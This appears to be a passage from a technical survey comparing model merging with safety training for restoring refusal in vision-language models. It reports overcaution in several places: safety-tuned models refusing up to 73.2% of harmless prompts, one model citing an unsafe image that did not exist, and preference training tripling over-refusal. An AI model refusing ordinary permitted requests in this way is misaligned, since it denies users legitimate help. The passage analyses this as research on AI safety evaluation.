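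This step lowered the AMBER rate in all 24 comparisons, to between 20.4% and 25.2% for the 3B model. The rate fell much less for InternVL3.5-8B, from 65.0–69.9% to 61.2–63.6%. A developer who needs this step loses much of the advantage of merging.

### Small models

A smaller model may have less spare capacity to absorb a merge. Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision* describes a project to add images to Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter chat model that covers more than 70 languages. The team follows the Aya Vision recipe, training with LoRA and then merging with the original model. It had not yet tested the merge at this size and was still trying values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. No result seems to have followed, and Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), a later overview of the research programme, gives no merging score.

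Other evidence is mixed on whether smaller models are harder to merge. In the *MergeHEIR* experiments, merging raised hallucination by 21 points in the 3B model but less than 5 in the 7B model. However, the 3B specialists had trained with twice the LoRA rank and twice the learning rate, so their weights may simply have moved further. In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, late-layer merging improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B's visual scores.

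The Tiny Aya Vision team's preliminary tests provide a way to detect a loss of vision. On the multiple-choice test CVQA, the text model scored 25.6% without the images, about what guessing would give. After visual training on English data, the vision-language model scored 45.5%. If a merged model's score falls back close to 25.6%, the merge has removed most of what the model gained from images.

### Mixture-of-experts models

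Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Averaging two models' weights can change which experts are used. Suppose each token goes to one expert, and one model's router gives three experts the scores 3, 0 and 2, while the other's gives them 0, 3 and 2. The first model uses the first expert, and the second model uses the second. The average scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the merged model uses the third expert, which neither original model would have used.

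In *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of the text model OLMoE, one trained for mathematics and one for programming. In the merged model, 50.11% of expert choices differed from those of the original models, and almost every token went to a different expert in at least one layer. Putting an original router back into the merged model recovered much of its lost performance. They conclude that bad routing is a main cause of failure, and propose a way to recalibrate the merged router without gradient training.

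Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* that changed routing is not enough to show a fault. Across three model families, merging changed 26.5% to 54.3% of the expert sets, mostly because the inputs to the router changed, not the router's weights. The original and new expert sets also produced similar outputs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. Making the merged models use the original routes changed accuracy on science questions by less than two points in either direction, with no reliable gain.

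Their test could detect bad routing. After they scrambled the routers in four layers of OLMoE, restoring the correct routes raised accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 points. Both groups' results can be correct because they used different merging methods and tasks, and they restored routing differently. Huang, Shi and colleagues put back the router itself, which then computed new routes inside the merged model, while Wang, Gu and colleagues reused the routes that the original model had already computed.

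These experiments merged text specialists, and neither group measured refusal. For a vision-language model with a mixture-of-experts backbone, the number of changed routes would be a poor warning sign. A better test is to run the merged model with the vision-tuned router, then with the chat model's router, and measure refusal and visual accuracy each time. If either swap restores a lost ability, routing is at least part of the problem.

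## How should a merged model be chosen, and does it beat further training?

Merging gives a developer one candidate model for every mixing weight tried, so the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Lee and colleagues used a single score, the average of safety and visual accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(100 - \frac{A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{image}}}{2}\right) + V\right]$$

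Here A_text and A_image are the attack success rates on text requests and on requests with images, and V is accuracy on the visual benchmarks, all in percent. The chosen merge of a safety-tuned and a chat-tuned model has an average attack success rate of 0.5% and visual accuracy of 61.6%, so it scores 80.5. The unmerged vision-tuned model has an average attack success rate of 75.3% and visual accuracy of 64.3%, so it scores 44.5.

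### Problems with a single score

A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would have an attack success rate of 0% and visual accuracy of 0%. It would score 50, more than five points above the unmerged model. A model that refused every harmful request and guessed at every visual question would score about 67, because guessing gets half of MME's two-way questions right and a quarter of the four-way questions in the other two benchmarks, for an average accuracy of about 33%. The merged model scores well above both, but a score in the sixties does not show that a model is usable.

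The score also leaves out over-refusal, which affects how models rank in the paper's experiments with Vicuna. Safety tuning after visual training produced a model that scores 69.4 even though it refused 92.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Mixing the safety data into visual training produced a model that refused only 27.8% of them and was 21 points more accurate on visual questions. It scores lower, at 65.7, because it still gave harmful answers to about half of the text requests. Some developers might prefer the first model, but its higher score doesn't account for its main fault.

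Averaging text and image safety also hides which of the two is weaker. A model with attack success rates of 40% on text and 0% on images gets the same score as one with the rates reversed. A merge with the original chat model should mainly improve text safety, so a developer needs to see the two rates separately.

Lee and colleagues also chose the 40:60 ratio on the same benchmarks they used to report the result, which tends to make the chosen ratio look better than it is. This could easily explain the linear merge's 0.6-point lead over DARE on the combined score, but it can't explain the fall in image attack success from 96.2% to below 1%.

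### A sounder procedure

The simplest safeguard is to choose the mixing weight on one set of examples and report results on another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, where they merged vision-language models with specialised text models. They used 20% of each benchmark to choose settings and the other 80% to test them, and found that results on the two parts agreed closely as the search went on.

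A 20% sample can be too small to measure over-refusal, though, since it contains only 50 XSTest prompts. If a model's true refusal rate is 30%, the standard error on 50 prompts is about 6.5 points, and two neighbouring mixing weights will often appear in the wrong order by chance. It is also better to report the final result on at least one benchmark that wasn't used to choose the model. Examples from the same benchmark share the same style of attack, so a random split doesn't test whether the model can refuse attacks in a new style.

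Instead of maximising one average, a developer can set limits in advance and look for the safest model within them. For a merge with the original chat model, where text safety has the most to gain, the rule could be

$$\min_{\alpha}\; A_{\text{text}}(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\alpha) \ge V(1) - \delta,\quad R(\alpha) \le r,\quad A_{\text{image}}(\alpha) \le A_{\text{image}}(1)$$

where R is the over-refusal rate, δ the largest acceptable loss of visual accuracy and r the highest acceptable over-refusal rate. The last condition rules out any merge that makes image safety worse. The chat model's own over-refusal rate is a natural value for r, but not if the chat model was overcautious to begin with. LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68.0% of XSTest, and few developers would want to allow that much.

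R should cover harmless requests with images as well as text, because a merged model could pass the text-only XSTest and still refuse to describe a photo of a kitchen knife.

Plotting all four measures at every mixing weight helps because the weight that scores best may be at the edge of a sharp drop. If refusal returns suddenly between α = 0.6 and α = 0.5, a developer should test more values in that range and choose one safely past the change. The full curve also lets developers with different limits choose their own weight without repeating the experiment.

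### Broken answers that count as safe

A low attack success rate can mean that the model has stopped giving proper answers. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) provide an example in *SGM*. Their method weakens neurons associated with toxic output while the model runs, rather than merging weights, and they choose those neurons using images and text together. For comparison, they applied an earlier method for text models to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using corrections learned from text alone.

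Both versions gave harmful answers to 6% of 313 requests from MM-SafetyBench, compared with about 45% for the unmodified model. By that measure alone, the two versions were equally good.

| Measure | Corrections from text only | Corrections from images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 6 | 6 |
| Answers under 50 tokens | 161 of 313 | 3 of 313 |
| Median answer length (tokens) | 23 | 88 |
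| Share of the original MM-Vet score kept (%) | 78.7 | 92.9 |

With the text-derived corrections, about half of the answers were very short, and the model lost more than a fifth of its score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability. It was also about 160 times as likely to end its answer before the first word, although the chance was below 0.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that these corrections suppress the model's output too strongly.

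The judge makes this problem hard to notice. In the published evaluation prompt, GPT-4 receives only the answer, not the question, and labels it safe unless it contains unsafe content. An answer that breaks off after a few harmless words therefore counts as safe. The classifier that Lee and colleagues used has a similar weakness with muddled answers.

Length alone doesn't identify a broken answer, because a good refusal can also be short. A developer should sort a sample of the "safe" answers into refusals, harmless but useful answers, and incoherent or unfinished ones, and should also record the refusal rate. The same study tested ECSO, a defence that replaces the image with a written caption when the first answer looks unsafe. ECSO lowered the rate of harmful answers to 14% but raised the refusal rate from 0.6% to 40.7%.

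### Which merging method and settings?

Xu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of methods for merging a text model into a vision-language model. They mostly merged in text models with an extra skill, such as Chinese, Japanese or mathematics, and they didn't measure refusal. The table gives the average over ten combinations of model and benchmark, all of which include images, and the time for one merge on a single A800 chip.

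| Method | Also requires | Average score | Time per merge (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged model | – | 20.4 | – |
| Task arithmetic | Search for settings | 38.0 | 3 |
| DARE | Search for settings | 37.7 | 3 |
| NaN | Nothing | 37.1 | 3 |
| TIES | Search for settings | 36.8 | 3 |
| Fisher merging | Calibration examples | 33.9 | 158 |
| MetaGPT | Nothing | 33.3 | 4 |
| TSV | Nothing | 29.9 | 45 |
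| RegMean | Calibration examples | 25.8 | 58 |
| WUDI | Nothing | 24.3 | 18 |

Task arithmetic, the simplest method, had the best average. DARE scored almost as high, probably because the researchers combined its random dropping of weight changes with the same adjustable coefficients that task arithmetic uses. NaN, which calculates its coefficients from the size of each model's weights, came within a point of the best without searching for coefficients, so it is a quick way to check whether a merge is worth pursuing.

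Some merges failed completely, which the averages don't show. After merging with RegMean and WUDI, the vision-language model Idefics2 scored about 5 out of 100 on an instruction-following test, compared with 75.9 for task arithmetic. A model that follows instructions this poorly would probably produce few harmful answers, so a safety benchmark alone might rank it among the best.

Nearly all the improvement over the unmerged models came from instruction following, which rose by 28.1 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the two languages. The vision-language models tested had not had instruction tuning. Merging Qwen2-VL-7B with the text-only chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct raised its score on the same test from 33.0 to 76.1, so a general habit of responding, learned only from text, became usable with images. Chat training also teaches models to refuse, so this result is encouraging for developers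 who started from a raw pretrained model and must merge with a separately trained chat model. But following an instruction about a picture requires much less judgment than recognising that the picture makes a request dangerous.

Merging often weakened visual perception. On the general questions in MathVista, which depend more on reading the picture than on calculation, merging with a maths model lowered the score from 48.8% to 48.2% with DARE, 44.4% with task arithmetic and 23.8% with MetaGPT.

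The study also questions the rule that the two models' coefficients must add up to 1. Keeping to this rule cost nothing in many cases, but in one case the best available score was 25% lower than without it. For restoring refusal, dropping the rule has a specific meaning. Let c again be the change from chat training and v the change from visual training. If both coefficients apply to changes from the pretrained model, then

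$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda_{\text{vis}}(c + v) + \lambda_{\text{chat}}\,c = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (\lambda_{\text{vis}} + \lambda_{\text{chat}})\,c + \lambda_{\text{vis}}\,v$$

When the coefficients add up to 1, the chat training keeps its normal strength and the formula is ordinary interpolation with α = λ_vis. With coefficients of 0.9 (λ_vis) and 0.5, the merged model keeps 90% of the visual update but applies the chat training at 1.4 times its normal strength. That could restore more refusal for the same loss of visual ability, but it risks more over-refusal. It also requires the pretrained weights as a third checkpoint.

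Xu and colleagues found that when there were two or three settings to choose, Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, needed the fewest trials. Methods that moved step by step from a starting point often stopped at a poor setting on instruction-following tasks. A single mixing weight doesn't need an optimiser, but this result suggests testing values across the whole range rather than moving down from α = 1 and stopping when the score first gets worse.

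Testing candidate merged models takes far longer than making them. One DARE merge took about three minutes, but searching 100 settings took 19 to 46 hours per benchmark and cost roughly $1,600 to $8,000, including fees for the models that judged the answers. Testing ten values of one mixing weight should take about a tenth of the time and money. In Lee and colleagues' setup, the visual benchmarks took about 90 minutes per model on four A100 chips, so testing ten merged models would take about 15 hours. Their safety tuning took about one hour on four H100s. Merging requires no training data or training run, but it may not save much computing time if the developer tests the merged models properly.

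### Three kinds of safety training

Lee and colleagues tested three ways of training for safety alongside their merge. Multitask training mixes VLGuard into the visual training data. Sequential training uses VLGuard alone, after visual training is finished. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers, here from SPA-VL, a dataset of harmful requests with images. They applied it to Tulu-2 because LLaMA-2 Chat's earlier, similar training would have made the effect hard to isolate.

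| Model | Attack success, text (%) | Attack success, images (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Visual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no safety training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA-2, multitask | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| LLaMA-2, sequential | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tulu-2, no safety training | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| Tulu-2, preference training | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

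On average across the image tests, multitask training almost eliminated harmful answers, but attacks still succeeded 39.5% of the time on SIUO, which tests images and text that are harmful in combination. The training barely affected visual accuracy or over-refusal, and it did little to reduce harmful answers to text-only requests.

This is roughly the reverse of what a merge with the original chat model should do, so the two could work well together. A developer would mix image safety data into visual training, then merge back to recover refusal on text. The merge would scale down the new image refusals along with the rest of the visual update. Lee and colleagues' merge suggests that refusal can survive this, since it kept only 40% of the change from safety tuning and the resulting model was still very safe. No one appears to have tested the combination.

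Sequential training gave the safest model of the five, but also the one with the highest over-refusal rate and lowest visual accuracy. Its over-refusal rate of 73.2% is not far above LLaMA-2 Chat's original 68.0%, but with Vicuna the rate rose to more than three times the original chat model's. In one published example, the tuned LLaMA-2 model refused a question about terrorist recruitment, saying "the image is unsafe", although there was no image. It seems to have learned a standard refusal along with some ability to tell when to use it.

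The loss of visual accuracy is less serious than the average suggests. The score fell by only 5.2 points on MMBench and 2.8 on SEEDBench, but on MME it fell from 61.2% to 2.01%. Guessing on MME gives about 50%, so weaker vision alone would not explain a score of 2%. The model was most likely refusing the questions or answering in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Without MME, average accuracy fell from 66.2% to 62.2%.

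The merged model averages 61.6% across the three benchmarks. If it scored only 2% on MME, it would need to average about 91% on the other two, so it must have recovered most of the lost MME score. Much of its advantage over the safety-tuned model may therefore come from answering simple questions normally again, with little change in how well it understands images.

Preference training greatly reduced harmful answers but left far more than the merge did, and it nearly tripled over-refusal. The text figure of 19.5% may be slightly too low, because weighting the two text benchmarks as in the other rows gives about 23%. Again, most of the visual loss was on MME, where the score dropped from 63.2% to 50.2%. Training took about 18 hours.

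The Vicuna experiment is a better comparison because every method used the same backbone. After preference training with SPA-VL, attacks succeeded 33.9% of the time on text and 21.3% on images, over-refusal was 57.0%, and visual accuracy was 57.2%. The merged model was much safer and refused fewer harmless questions, but its visual accuracy was almost eight points lower. Multitask training kept visual accuracy at 60.9%, with an image attack success rate of 8.0%. A developer who needs to keep visual accuracy would do better with one of the trained models.

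These results don't show that merging can replace safety training, because one of the merged models needed that training first. Merging undid much of the damage from the training, but a shorter round of safety tuning, or one that included ordinary visual questions, might have avoided some of it. Lee and colleagues did not compare merging with either alternative. They also caution that merging may work less well when the models' training differs more.

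### Adding text data instead of merging

Developers often try to protect language ability by including text-only examples in visual training. Dash and colleagues compared this with merging. They trained versions of the 8B Aya Vision model with 0%, 10% and 30% text data and measured how often a judge preferred each version's answers to Pangea-7B's.

| Text data in visual training | Preferred on prompts with images (%) | Preferred on text prompts (%) |
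|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| 10% | 55.7 | 74.3 |
| 30% | 54.4 | 75.8 |

Training with 10% text data recovered nearly all the available improvement on text prompts, and tripling the amount added little. Merging the model trained without text data at α = 0.4 gave about the same result on text prompts but a much higher win rate on image prompts, around 70%. Each proportion of text data also required a separate 31,000-step training run, while every mixing weight used the same trained model.

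These are measures of answer quality, and refusal could behave differently. Ordinary text examples might not teach a model to refuse, so a developer using this approach would need to add harmful requests paired with good refusals. Merging needs only the weights, which helps because the data that taught the original chat model to refuse is often unavailable. For example, Lee and colleagues note that Meta has not published LLaMA-2 Chat's exact training recipe.

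A developer can also combine text data with merging, as Pikabea and colleagues did with multilingual text.

### Training only the neurons linked to safety

Safety training may do less damage if it changes fewer weights. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, train about 0.03% of a vision-language model's parameters. They choose them in four steps:

1. Run harmless requests, requests with a harmful image and requests with harmful text through the model in six languages.
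2. In each layer, score every neuron by how active it is and how strongly it affects the layer's output, and keep the top 10% for each kind of request.
3. Remove the neurons that also rank highly on harmless requests, then keep those that respond to both harmful images and harmful text.
4. From these, keep the neurons that English shares with at least one other language, and train only them on English safety examples.

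The table gives attack success rates averaged over ten languages. Every request includes an image, so the "harmful text" columns do not measure text-only safety.

| Parameters trained (attack success, %) | Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful image | Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful text | Gemma-3-4B, harmful image | Gemma-3-4B, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 19.6 | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| All | 17.7 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
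| LoRA | 14.8 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Random neurons, 0.03% | 19.3 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 14.5 |
| Selected neurons, 0.03% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Choosing which neurons to train clearly helped, but training the same number of random neurons achieved 49% to 62% of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore comes from safety training on a very small number of weights, regardless of which ones.

General ability changed little after training. Qwen3-VL's score on MMMU, a college-level test, went from 50.9% to 51.1%. The effect on over-refusal varied by model. Out of 218 harmless requests with images, Qwen3-VL refused 15 before training and 14 after, but Gemma's refusals rose from 4 to 20. Full training and LoRA had nearly the same effect on Gemma, so the increase seems to come more from the safety data than from the choice of which neurons to train.

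Shi and colleagues also used a combined score to choose how many neurons to keep in step 2. They rescaled each of five measures so that the worst of four settings got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the results. Keeping 10% of neurons scored 89.1 and keeping 20% scored 80.3, although each setting was better on two measures and they tied on the fifth. A difference of 0.22 points on MMMU accounts for more than six of the roughly nine points between their combined scores. Rescaling can make a trivial difference look decisive, which is another reason to examine the measures separately.

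The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. On harmful images, the trained Qwen3-VL's rate was 10.0% when judged by Qwen-Guard and 1.7% when judged by Llama-Guard. Comparing this method with a merge would require the same judge for both, and Shi and colleagues did not include merging among their baselines. They also started from released models with fairly low attack success rates, so the method has not been tested on models with the near-total loss of image safety that Lee and colleagues' models had.

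### What each option requires

The training times below are for 7B models on four H100s, except for selective tuning, which used one A800.

| Option | Data | Training | Starting checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with the original chat model | Test data only | None | Vision-language model and original chat model |
| Lee and colleagues' merge | VLGuard and conversations about images | About 1 hour of safety tuning, plus chat tuning | Vision-language model |
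| Multitask safety training | VLGuard and the full visual training data | Visual training from the start, about 6 hours | Original chat model |
| Sequential safety training | VLGuard | About 1 hour | Vision-language model |
| Preference training | SPA-VL | About 18 hours | Vision-language model |
| Text data in visual training | Text examples, including refusals, and the full visual training data | A full run for each proportion tested | Original chat model |
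| Selective safety tuning | 983 examples in each of six languages and 10,000 harmless requests | Three passes over the English examples | Vision-language model |

A developer who has the original chat model but no safety training data can only merge that model with the vision-language model, which is worth trying if the loss of refusal is mainly on text. If harmful images are the main concern, the developer will need safety examples with images. Multitask training suits a model that has not yet had visual training, because the safety data adds little to a run that is needed anyway. For a finished model, starting with an hour of sequential tuning takes less compute, and merging the tuned model with its earlier version may reduce the over-refusal that the tuning causes.
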